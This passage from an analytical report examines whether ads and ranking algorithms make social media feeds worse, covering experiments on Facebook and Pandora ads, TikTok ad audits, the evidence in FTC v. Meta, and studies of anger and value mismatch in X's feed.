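Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Extending Pandora's straight line down to zero ads predicts 7.6% more listening than on the usual settings. That would mean Pandora's normal ads cut listening by about 7%, which is close to the 9.4% gap in time spent on Facebook. The extension is a guess, since no group averaged fewer than 2.7 ads an hour, but the two experiments roughly agree about time. Only the Facebook researchers also asked people what the service was worth to them, and on that measure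 ads made almost no difference.

That could mean the ads do people little harm, or that the payment people want for giving up Facebook is an insensitive measure of irritation. A person who leaves for a month loses touch with friends and groups, with or without ads. If those friends account for most of the $32, even very annoying ads would change the figure little. An annoyed Pandora listener, by contrast, can play much the same songs somewhere else. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would account for people using Facebook less and still wanting nearly as much money to leave it.

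The ads also differ. A Facebook user can scroll past an ad in a second, whereas a Pandora ad stops the music. Some ads are even welcome. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) describe a search engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied than people who saw fewer. This may be because people often search for things they want to buy.

The growth over time on Pandora is consistent with the Facebook result. Most people in the Facebook survey had been in their group for years, so any slow effect had had time to build up, and the researchers measured it only once. But the Pandora experiment makes the problem of missing people look more serious. If 40% of Pandora's lost hours came from people who had stopped listening, a survey of active listeners would have missed those people.

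Pandora's figures can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the harm ads do to listeners. Hours of listening don't measure wellbeing, and nobody asked these listeners whether they were satisfied. Someone who turned off the radio and read a book may have lost nothing.

### Counting ads on TikTok

Outside researchers cannot withhold ads from a random group of TikTok users, but they can count the ads that appear in the feed. Two teams published such counts in 2026, both using automated accounts that scrolled through the feed.

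In *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), Sabri, Mai and colleagues ran 56 accounts in the United States in March and April 2026. They recorded 80,169 videos, including 24,255 ads. Ads therefore made up about 30% of all videos, or about 43 ads for every 100 ordinary videos.

Sabri and colleagues called the 29.4% TikTok ad load in the first of their two studies comparable to that of American cable television, which carries 13.3 minutes of ads an hour. But the TikTok figure is the share of items that are ads, and the time they take up depends on how quickly the viewer skips them. If a viewer spends 20 seconds on each ordinary video and skips each ad after two, an ad load of 29.4% comes to about two and a half minutes an hour, far less than on cable. If the viewer spends as long on ads as on other videos, it comes to almost 18 minutes, clearly more than on cable.

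Ad load also varied with what the accounts did. Ads made up 25.7% of the feed for accounts that only scrolled, 30.8% for those that liked videos, and 35.2% for those that shared them. Ad load also rose as each account watched more. The accounts chose videos to like or share at random, including ads, which may have led TikTok to show them more ads. A person who never likes an ad might see fewer. Accounts with a stated age of 26 got more ads than those with a stated age of 46, while the difference between cheap and expensive phones could have been due to chance.

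Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did a smaller audit in December 2025 with accounts that appeared to be in Germany, mainly to test whether TikTok obeys the Digital Services Act, an EU law that bans showing minors ads based on profiling. They paired three teenage accounts with three adult ones, gave each pair an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, and ran them for an hour a day over ten days. Of the 7,095 videos, including ads, 1,346 (19.0%) were advertising of some kind.

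The American figure is about 50% higher than the German one, but the two teams counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that Americans see more ads. When a company buys an ad from TikTok, TikTok labels the video itself. When a company pays a creator directly to praise a product, TikTok isn't part of the deal, and the label appears only if the creator switches on a setting. Sabri and colleagues counted every labelled video, including creators' paid partnerships, and deliberately left out unlabelled promotion. Solarova and colleagues tried to count the unlabelled promotion as well.

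Their figures make it possible to apply both definitions to the same feeds. The table leaves out the teenage accounts because the American audit included none.

| What counts as an ad | German audit, adult accounts | US audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ads bought from TikTok | 11.0% | no separate figure |
| Those, plus promotion labelled by creators | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| Those, plus unlabelled promotion | 23.0% | not counted |

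On the definition the two audits share, ads made up 11.8% of the German feeds and 30.2% of the American ones, a much wider gap than the one between the headline figures. This doesn't show that TikTok sells more ads in America, because the German accounts used the website and the American ones used the phone app, in different months and with different habits. One person's impression is also a poor guide to how many ads TikTok shows, since ads bought from TikTok made up 13% of the feed of the adult interested in fitness but 0.6% of the feed of the adult interested in beauty.

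The beauty account still saw plenty of promotion, nearly all of it unlabelled. Across the whole audit, creators had labelled only 52 of the 803 promotional videos that hadn't gone through TikTok's ad system. The difference between labelled and total promotion was most striking for the teenagers. Labelled advertising was under 2% of what they saw, and unlabelled promotion made up another 9%.

Unlabelled promotion also tends to suit the viewer's interests. About nine in ten of the unlabelled ads that the teenage accounts saw matched their assigned interest, partly because a feed full of beauty videos will contain many people selling make-up. These promotions are probably less jarring than an ad for car insurance and harder to recognise as advertising, so a feed can seem to have fewer ads than it does.

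Nobody knows exactly how many creators' videos are paid promotions. Solarova and colleagues used an AI model to check three frames of each video for signs such as discount codes and product endorsements, and human checkers agreed with its classification about nine times in ten. But neither the model nor the checkers could tell whether a creator who praised a lipstick had been paid to do so or just liked it.

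### Paying for a feed without ads

If ads make a feed worse for users, some people should be willing to pay to avoid them, and Meta now sells that option in parts of Europe. Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025) listed the British price for a first account as £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 in the phone apps. In the EU, Meta had already cut the price of its ad-free plan in November 2024. Under pressure from regulators, it also began offering less personalised ads to people who didn't pay, as Chan (2024) reported in *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*.

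Subscription Insider, a trade publication, called early uptake in Europe "modest" without giving a number. The Facebook experiment would lead you to expect this, because even at the top of its confidence interval, ads cost the typical user about $3 a month, and the plan's price of £2.99 is about $4. However, the plan also covers Instagram, which the experiment didn't, and even if the typical user is indifferent to ads, a minority may dislike them enough to pay more.

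Refusing to pay is also weak evidence that people don't mind ads. In a poll by the consultancy Forrester, 70% of respondents said they definitely or probably wouldn't pay for a Meta subscription. But the question was about premium plans in general, and many of the reasons people gave had little to do with advertising. Some said the free version was good enough or that they already had too many subscriptions. Others objected to giving Meta any money, and they might refuse to pay even if they hated the ads.

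Meta's newer plans make subscriptions even harder to interpret, and we could learn almost nothing about ads from a rise in its total number of subscribers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram outlines add-on subscription offerings*, reports that Instagram Plus costs $3.99 a month and that its selling points are features such as Super Hearts and Story Spotlights. Bell (2026), in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, reports that by September the company was selling Meta One plans to businesses, creators and heavy users of AI for between $2.99 and $499 a month.

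Pandora's experiment is easier to interpret because the groups differed only in their ads. An ad-free subscription cost $4.99 a month at the time. By the end, one more ad per hour had led about 1.5 more people per thousand listeners to subscribe and about 3.4 more to stop listening altogether. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while the younger listeners were more likely to leave. A company that judged how annoying its ads were by counting new subscribers would have missed about 70% of the people who subscribed or left because of the extra ad.

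## FTC v. Meta: a court asks whether Facebook and Instagram got worse

In the spring of 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia spent more than six weeks hearing a case that depended partly on whether Facebook and Instagram had got worse for their users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, had sued their owner, Meta, in December 2020. It argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", or keeping up with friends and family online. The FTC said the only other apps in that market were Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe. Judge James Boasberg, who decided the case without a jury, ruled for Meta in November 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes surveys and experiments that Meta had run on its own users.

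### Why a case about free apps needed a measure of quality

To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta has monopoly power, meaning that it would make the most profit by charging well above the competitive price. The most direct proof is a high price, but Facebook and Instagram have always been free. The FTC therefore argued that Meta had raised their quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a product after accounting for its quality. By this reasoning, a free app becomes more expensive when it gets worse, just as bread does when a bakery shrinks its loaves but keeps the price the same.

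For a feed, a simple version of the idea is:

value to the user = value of the posts − (number of ads × average annoyance per ad)

If the money price stays at zero, the quality-adjusted price goes up whenever this value goes down.

Courts often decide which products compete by imagining that one company owns a group of them and asking whether it would raise their prices by about 5%. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg instead asked whether their owner would make the most money by making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition. He conceded that nobody can observe the answer. There is also no unit for measuring a feed's quality. A feed could be 5% worse because it carries a few more ads or because its videos are slightly duller, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

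The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that Boasberg rejected the FTC's evidence of falling quality but appeared to accept the concept. The evidence concerned ads, users' opinions of the apps, and posts from friends.

### More ads, and better ones

*Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025) says that Meta had more than tripled the ad load on Facebook and in Instagram's main feed, and that nobody would cheer if a television station did the same. Meta answered that its ads had improved and that showing more of them didn't make the apps worse.

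Boasberg accepted that ads do some harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the company's board that ad load was a "tax", and the top two complaints in one Instagram survey were both about seeing too many ads. But Boasberg thought users disliked ads only slightly. People in Facebook's ad-free group spent only 7% more time there, and Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would raise their use by 3%. Fewer than 0.01% of users had taken up the ad-free plan in Europe, whereas ad-free Netflix sells for $17.99 a month. The Netflix comparison proves little, because that price also pays for the films and series, while Instagram's posts are free.

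The judge then held that the number of ads means little unless their quality and relevance are also considered. An ad for something the user wants bothers them less than an ugly, irrelevant one. Meta had also added features that might outweigh the extra ads.

Boasberg inferred from Meta's interest in profit that its ads had improved. A profit-maximizing company keeps adding ads until the revenue from one more would be offset by the revenue lost as people use the app less. Meta was therefore probably already showing as many ads as users would tolerate. If a higher ad load later became profitable, the ads must have begun to bother users less. He found support for this in an internal Meta rule that allowed increases in ad load only when ad quality was rising. People had also become steadily more likely to buy something or subscribe to a service after seeing an ad.

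But a higher ad load can have causes other than better ads. Showing more ads can also become profitable if demand from advertisers raises the price of extra slots, or if users have fewer places to go, which is what the FTC was trying to prove. The buying rate is also incomplete evidence, because it doesn't measure how much the ads annoyed people who bought nothing.

Meta may not have started by showing the maximum number of ads either. Boasberg himself wrote that once Facebook's mobile app "had won a foothold, Meta squeezed it for all it was worth". The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (Salop, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2026), by six economists who support the FTC, quotes this line. If Meta held ads back until the app was established, it could have shown more later without the ads getting better. The FTC also pointed to increases in ads on Instagram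 in 2015 and 2018 for which Meta's documents didn't discuss ad quality.

Scott Hemphill, the FTC's expert witness, testified that in a more competitive market, Meta would have shown the same number of ads and let users enjoy any improvement in them (Feiner, *When ads get better, Meta shows users more of them*). His answer works even if the ads did improve.

| | Value of the posts | Ads | Annoyance per ad | Value to the user |
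|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ten years ago | $1.00 | 10 | 3¢ | $0.70 |
| Feed today | $1.20 | 30 | 1¢ | $0.90 |
| Feed today if Meta had kept to ten ads | $1.20 | 10 | 1¢ | $1.10 |

In this example the ads still cost the user 30 cents an hour in total, so tripling their number hasn't made the feed worse, and better posts have improved it. But the user would be another 20 cents an hour better off if Meta had passed the gain from better ads on to the user.

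A monopolist could behave this way too. If each ad becomes a third as annoying, it can show three times as many without irritating users more than before. Meta's rule is therefore weak evidence that it faced competition. Boasberg concluded that Meta had held its quality-adjusted price at "the same, competitive level". That follows only if the old level was competitive and competition wouldn't have pushed it lower since. He assumed the first condition, introducing it with an "if", and Salop and colleagues object that he never established it.

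Hemphill's answer is economically sound, but nobody measured how many ads Facebook would show if it had stronger rivals. Reels, Meta's short-video format, offers a partial comparison. Meta shows fewer ads there than elsewhere in its apps, which the FTC attributed to competition from TikTok. But Reels is also newer, so Meta may have been holding ads back until people got used to it. Competition also doesn't guarantee few ads, since ads made up about 30% of the items in the American audit of TikTok.

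The 7% figure can also be read in two ways. Boasberg took it as a sign that ads do users little harm. Salop and colleagues argue that if removing every ad would gain Facebook only 7% more time, Meta has little reason to cut them, which is consistent with monopoly power. People may stay because the ads don't bother them or because they have no better alternative, and they would spend the same amount of time on the app in either case.

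Meta also sets ad load separately for each user, and shows fewer ads to people it expects to cut back on the app because of them. Feiner reported that the company calls them "needy users". The FTC offered this as further proof of monopoly, but Boasberg rejected that argument because cinemas and airlines also charge customers different prices. The practice does complicate the measurement, because if the people who mind ads most see fewer of them, ads will reduce the average time on the app by less than they would if everybody saw the same number.

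### What the opinion surveys measured

Meta regularly asks people how satisfied they are with Facebook and Instagram, whether the apps care about their users and whether they are good for the world. The scores fell over the years, and the FTC argued from this that the apps must have got worse. It also said that Meta scored about as low as a company can score on a measure that compares how much companies seem to care about their users.

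Curtis Cobb, the Meta vice-president who runs the surveys, testified that they mainly measure the company's reputation. Boasberg agreed, writing that asking people how they feel about Exxon Mobil would reveal very little about how good its oil is. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced plans to give much of his wealth to charity, and fell when Facebook blocked posts about protests against Covid lockdowns. They also varied widely between countries, although the apps are the same everywhere.

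The charity example is convincing. The comparison between countries is weaker, because people in Brazil and Germany use the same software but see different posts and ads, so they could reasonably rate their feeds differently.

The largest fall in the surveys' history followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when news reports revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Boasberg asked Hemphill whether a change like this concerned the product or only people's perception of it. Hemphill replied that Facebook hadn't changed when the story came out, but that users had become aware of a problem, which he called a "scales falling from your eyes effect". His point is fair, since someone who learns that their car has faulty brakes will rate it lower, and more accurately, even though the car hasn't changed. But if scores fall when news comes out,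 a chart of them can't show when the product got worse, or whether it did.

Boasberg acknowledged that the surveys pick up some reactions to the apps themselves, but thought that news affected the results much more. Cobb had admitted under questioning that people's experience of the product affects the scores, and had called the results very valuable for product development, according to the FTC. Meta cited a 2017 document in which people who saw no ads expressed much the same opinions as everyone else. The FTC objected that ad load was much lower then. The 2017 result could mean that ads hardly matter to people, or that questions about a company's character are too imprecise to detect the effect of ads.

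Boasberg also treated the answers to the three survey questions as a single measure of sentiment. A gift to charity could easily change someone's view of whether Facebook is good for the world without changing how satisfied they are with their feed, so his finding is less persuasive for the satisfaction question than for the other two.

Boasberg also discounted the surveys because they are poor predictors of what people do. One Meta study had found no consistent effect of sentiment on how often people posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. But this counts against the surveys only if behaviour is the better guide to quality. The FTC argued that if people are unhappy with an app and still use it as much as ever, they must lack alternatives. Boasberg answered that they did have alternatives and had been turning to them "in droves".

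### Friends' posts and Reels

Finally, the FTC argued that Meta had neglected the posts people come for. *Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) cites Facebook's log-in page, which in April 2025 still invited people to connect with friends and family, and an internal document that calls this the app's "primary use case". Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. Yet by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content.

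Meta said its feeds show fewer posts from friends because people now post less in public and share more in private messages and group chats, and because many long-standing users have friend lists full of people they no longer know well. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the cause and that the app was "running out" of friends' posts to show. Boasberg accepted Meta's explanation.

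It probably accounts for much of the decline, but ranking could still have contributed. People post partly for the replies. If a feed shows someone's holiday photos to fewer friends, that person gets fewer replies and may stop posting, which further shrinks the supply of friends' posts.

Facebook had also tested whether people would use the app more if it showed them more content from friends. It raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and lowered it by 20% in others. Time spent barely changed in either group, and Boasberg took this as evidence that users don't want the extra friends' content they ask for.

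The test changed only a small part of the feed. In 2025, original posts by friends made up less than 15% of what people saw in Facebook's main feed. At that share, a 20% change adds or removes fewer than 3 posts in every 100. The result shows how people react to a few extra posts, which are likely to be less interesting if the ranking had already put the best near the top. It can't be used to predict how people would react to a feed made up mostly of friends' posts. Like any test on only some users, it also couldn't detect an effect on how much their friends post.

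Equal time also does not mean equal value. If a user spends 30 seconds reading about a cousin's new baby in one version of the feed and 30 seconds watching a stranger clean a carpet in the other, the experiment would record no difference.

The evidence for Reels is much stronger. Instagram gave Reels to most users but not to a holdout group. People with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that no other set of features had done so well in a holdout test in his 17 years at the company. An equivalent experiment on Facebook gave similar results.

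With time up 48% and visits up about 10%, each visit lasted roughly a third longer, so most of the extra time came from people staying longer after they opened the app. Video takes time to watch, and a feed that starts the next clip automatically makes it easy to keep watching. The other two figures are better evidence that people valued Reels, because people had to decide to open the app again. These effects are real but far smaller than 48%.

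The holdout group could also watch short videos on TikTok, which Boasberg called "indistinguishable" from Reels. Some of the extra time on Instagram may therefore have come from people who would otherwise have watched much the same clips on TikTok. Meta gains a great deal from such a switch, while the viewer may gain only the convenience of using one app.

Boasberg supported the principle that actions are better evidence than words by citing an earlier case in which consumers said they preferred Kodak film but were content to buy other brands. Film buyers pay for what they choose and can see the alternatives on the shelf. Instagram users don't choose between a friend's photo and a Reel in the same way, because the software selects which one appears and the users mainly decide whether to keep scrolling.

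Boasberg also thought that forcing Reels on unwilling users would make no business sense. Meta was spending around $4 billion a year on Reels and earning less from it in the short term, because it carried fewer ads. This is good evidence that Meta feared losing people to TikTok, but not that people were happier watching Reels. Meta would have had the same reason to copy TikTok if short videos were merely hard to stop watching.

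### The missing comparison

Judge Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of a decade ago. Zuckerberg had testified that Meta would be "crushed" if it still offered its old apps. Both are probably right, but an app can improve for ten years and still be worse than it would have been with more competition. The FTC pointed out that monopolists commonly improve their products, and that Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft all introduced new features.

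Boasberg left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved but were still worse than they would have been with more competition. He wrote, however, that direct proof against "some unknown counterfactual is elusive". No experiment inside Meta could provide that proof, because the company can withhold ads or Reels from a random group of users but can't show them the Instagram that would exist if it had stayed independent. The FTC argued that it didn't need to say what a competitive Facebook would look like, and that a fall in one kind of quality counted against Meta unless Meta could link it to an improvement in another. But the FTC had the burden of proof, so uncertainty about the missing comparison favoured Meta.

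With no direct proof of a worse product, the case depended on whether Meta had serious competitors, and Boasberg again relied mainly on how much time people spent on each app. He considered the best single piece of evidence to be an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. That group cut its use by about two-thirds. List divided each app's share of the freed time by the share of time people had already been spending on it. For people cutting back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, so people turned to all four more than their usual habits would predict.

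This shows that the apps compete for spare minutes. But people who give up Facebook and watch TikTok may have found a substitute for news from their friends, or may just have had ten minutes to fill. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FTC's appeal, argues that changes in how people spend their time can't show which market the apps compete in without evidence of why people switched. Salop and colleagues compare the experiment to a power cut in a summer storm. People may go to an air-conditioned cinema, but cinemas don't limit what an electricity company can charge.

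Boasberg had other evidence that TikTok competes with Meta. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram at least 58% more than on earlier weekends. In India, which banned TikTok in 2020, time on Facebook rose by more than 60% within nine months, while it stayed flat in a weighted average of similar countries. This is strong evidence that TikTok takes attention from Meta, but much weaker evidence about the quality of their feeds, because people can switch between two feeds without being satisfied with either.

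### The appeal

The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Boasberg required proof that Meta is a monopolist now. The FTC's main legal argument is that he should have asked whether it was one when the agency sued, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). The date matters because Boasberg wrote that apps for keeping up with friends may still have been a separate market in 2020.

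The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that an appeals court would probably reverse findings of fact, including those on ads, surveys and friends' posts, only for clear error. The American Antitrust Institute argues that the court can review more freely whether Boasberg applied the right economic tests.

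Meta filed its answer in August, again stressing how little of the feed now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce and others also urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument by 27 August, according to the cover of a brief the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed in support of Meta. In early October the FTC was still pressing the judges to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

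## Anger and hostility in the feed of Twitter, now X

People often complain that X's ranking algorithm fills the feed with rage content. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about political opponents attract a lot of engagement on both Facebook and Twitter, but its evidence was correlational and left the algorithms' role unclear. People may see angry posts simply because they follow angry people. To blame the algorithm, researchers have to show that it adds anger beyond what users get from the accounts they chose to follow. They also have to show that users would rather not see the added anger before concluding that it makes the feed worse.

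### Ranked posts compared with the newest posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested both points in February 2023, when X was still Twitter. They recruited 806 American users through a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts in their ranked feed and covered the screen while it worked, so that participants didn't see the posts in advance. The researchers also collected the first ten posts from each participant's chronological feed.

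Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each post, they judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was about politics or a social issue, they rated how far it leaned left or right, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side.

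Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results. The table shows how far the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's ratings.

| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

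In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. For hostility towards political opponents, the shares were 46% and 38%. So the algorithm increased both, but both were already common in political posts from the accounts people had chosen to follow.

Posts from the ranked feed also made readers feel worse about the other political side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). These figures measure immediate reactions to single posts. To study whether affective polarization rises over weeks or months, other researchers have changed people's feeds for longer.

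Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked feed, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 SD. Measuring only happiness would therefore have made the algorithm appear to improve the feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and contented users seemed more likely to come back.

Overall, participants wanted the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted the ranked political posts less. The algorithm probably did better on other subjects, although the overall figure also depends on how many political posts each feed contained. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. How much ranking improved the feed therefore depends on whether quality is measured by time spent or by stated preference.

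The participants weren't typical of Twitter's users. Among them, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. They also had to judge every post, including ones they might normally have scrolled past.

The chronological baseline could also make the algorithm look better than it is. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write what the ranking rewards. The chronological feed therefore contains some of the algorithm's past influence, and subtracting one feed from the other leaves that influence out of the measured effect.

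### What happens when users choose the posts

If people don't want the political posts the algorithm picks, an obvious remedy is to rank posts by what they do want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had already collected, about twenty per person. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The researchers built each participant's new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

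Posts in the new feed were less angry, sad and anxious than those in Twitter's feed, and they made readers happier. They were also less partisan and less politically hostile, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat's new feed would tend to include fewer posts by Republicans sneering at Democrats, but about as many by Democrats sneering at Republicans.

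Twitter's algorithm had roughly the opposite effect. The other side wrote 11% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%. The ranked feed was angrier but somewhat less one-sided. The feed that users chose was more pleasant, but Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between it and Twitter's ranked feed in how readers felt about either political side. Someone who worries about users' moods therefore has more reason to prefer the chosen feed than someone who worries about polarization.

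This one-sidedness seems to be partly deliberate. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier Facebook research that defined people's own group by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may be embarrassed to find that they favour posts by their own race but comfortable favouring their own party.

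In the simulation, posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile post, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This did not lower the feed's quality by the users' own ratings, since tied posts had the same score.

The simulation could choose from only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked. Users might welcome polite posts from the other side, but the twenty may have included few of them. The ratings could also have influenced each other, since a person who dislikes a post may judge its author to be angrier. That would make the posts people wanted look calmer than they were. This effect is probably not the main explanation, because Milli and colleagues got broadly similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 judge the posts from their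 text alone.

### Comparing the feed with people's values

Asking people about individual posts shows what they want to read, but not necessarily what they care about. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's ranking with users' broader values. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. Each also installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow.

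A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated which values made For You more likely to promote a post, an effect they called amplification. X gave the biggest boost to posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts expressing caring, dependability, and concern for all people and for nature. The calculation excluded posts from accounts that users didn't follow, although For You shows many such posts.

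To compare a person's values with what X amplifies, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows an invented user and five of the 19 values, ordered by how much X amplified them in the study.

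| Value | Rank in amplification | Rank in importance to the user | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Security of society | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tradition | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Protecting nature | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. This user cares most about something that X demotes, but also cares a lot about security, which X promotes.

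The average correlation in the study was −0.15, slightly weaker than in the example. It was +0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, before any ranking. So people follow accounts that broadly share their values, and X's algorithm then tends to favour those accounts' less closely matching posts.

Posts that go against a user's values can be a minority of the feed even when the algorithm favors them. Suppose the accounts someone follows write 60 posts about caring and 10 about obeying rules, and the algorithm picks 15% of the posts about caring and 30% of those about rules. The user sees nine posts about caring and three about rules.

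*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a weaker mismatch. Participants ranked posts by values they chose to promote, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their existing feed. Both studies suggest that ranking by engagement is a poor guide to people's values. The evidence that it conflicts with those values is more mixed and depends on who the users are.

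The correlation between users' values and what X amplified was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues repeated the study and got −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The gap between the parties therefore looks reliable, but the algorithm seems close to neutral for Republicans.

The gap could exist even if X treats the two parties the same, because an algorithm that promoted tradition and security equally for everybody would better suit people who care about them.

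Participants also said which values they thought the algorithm promoted. Both Republicans and Democrats thought it leaned slightly towards their own, with correlations of +0.16 and +0.03 respectively. Democrats were right to see it as less suited to them than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated how well it suited them. This is a weakness of asking people to rate an algorithm, because they can't see what it leaves out.

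### Replies and the feedback loop

The algorithm learns from behaviour, so Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table gives the correlation between people's values and the values expressed in the posts they responded to.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
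| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Posts X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they were more likely to reply to content that didn't, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, so the table doesn't show that users were more likely to engage overall with content they disagreed with. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* nevertheless summarises the study as finding this.

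Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies matter so much because X gives them a large weight. If a user writes a furious reply to a politician's post, the model raises its estimate of how likely the user is to reply to similar posts. Those posts then score higher and appear nearer the top, where the user has more chances to reply. Each new reply strengthens the prediction.

This works only if a rare action outweighs common ones. The researchers say that X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If 6.8% of a user's interactions are replies, the rest are likes, and the predictions match this behaviour, then at the maximum weight replies contribute 0.068 × 27 = 1.84 to the total and likes contribute 0.93, so replies supply about two-thirds of the score. With the weights X published in August 2026, which counted a reply ten times as heavily as a like, replies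 would supply about 42%.

The figure of 27 comes from code that Twitter released in 2023, more than a year before the study collected its data. Twitter updated the file soon after publishing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so the weight on replies may have been different by 2024. CSMaP relayed a reading that compared replies with reposts, and the figure fits that reading only if likes and reposts had the same weight.

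There is also little evidence about replies. The researchers had 961 interactions with labelled posts, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were only about 65, divided between two parties. The difference between −0.07 and +0.06 could easily come from a few people being in a bad mood.

Even if the correlations for replies are accurate, the loop doesn't fully explain the results. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all leaned towards their values, yet in the main study what X amplified for them leaned slightly away. For Democrats, amplification was further from their values than even their replies were. Rank correlations don't combine neatly, but it is hard to see how an algorithm that learned only from each user's own likes, reposts and replies would produce these results.

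X's model may also learn from other users' behavior. Epstein and colleagues found that posts popular across the whole platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the model predicts that people will respond to whatever is already popular, Democrats would see more posts that don't fit their values, whether or not they reply to them. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to respond to posts they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

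The loop still needs a causal test, according to the paper. That would mean changing the ranking for some users and watching what they do. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) shows that outsiders can change people's feeds without a platform's help, though its experiment was about hostile posts rather than replies.

### What counts as rage content

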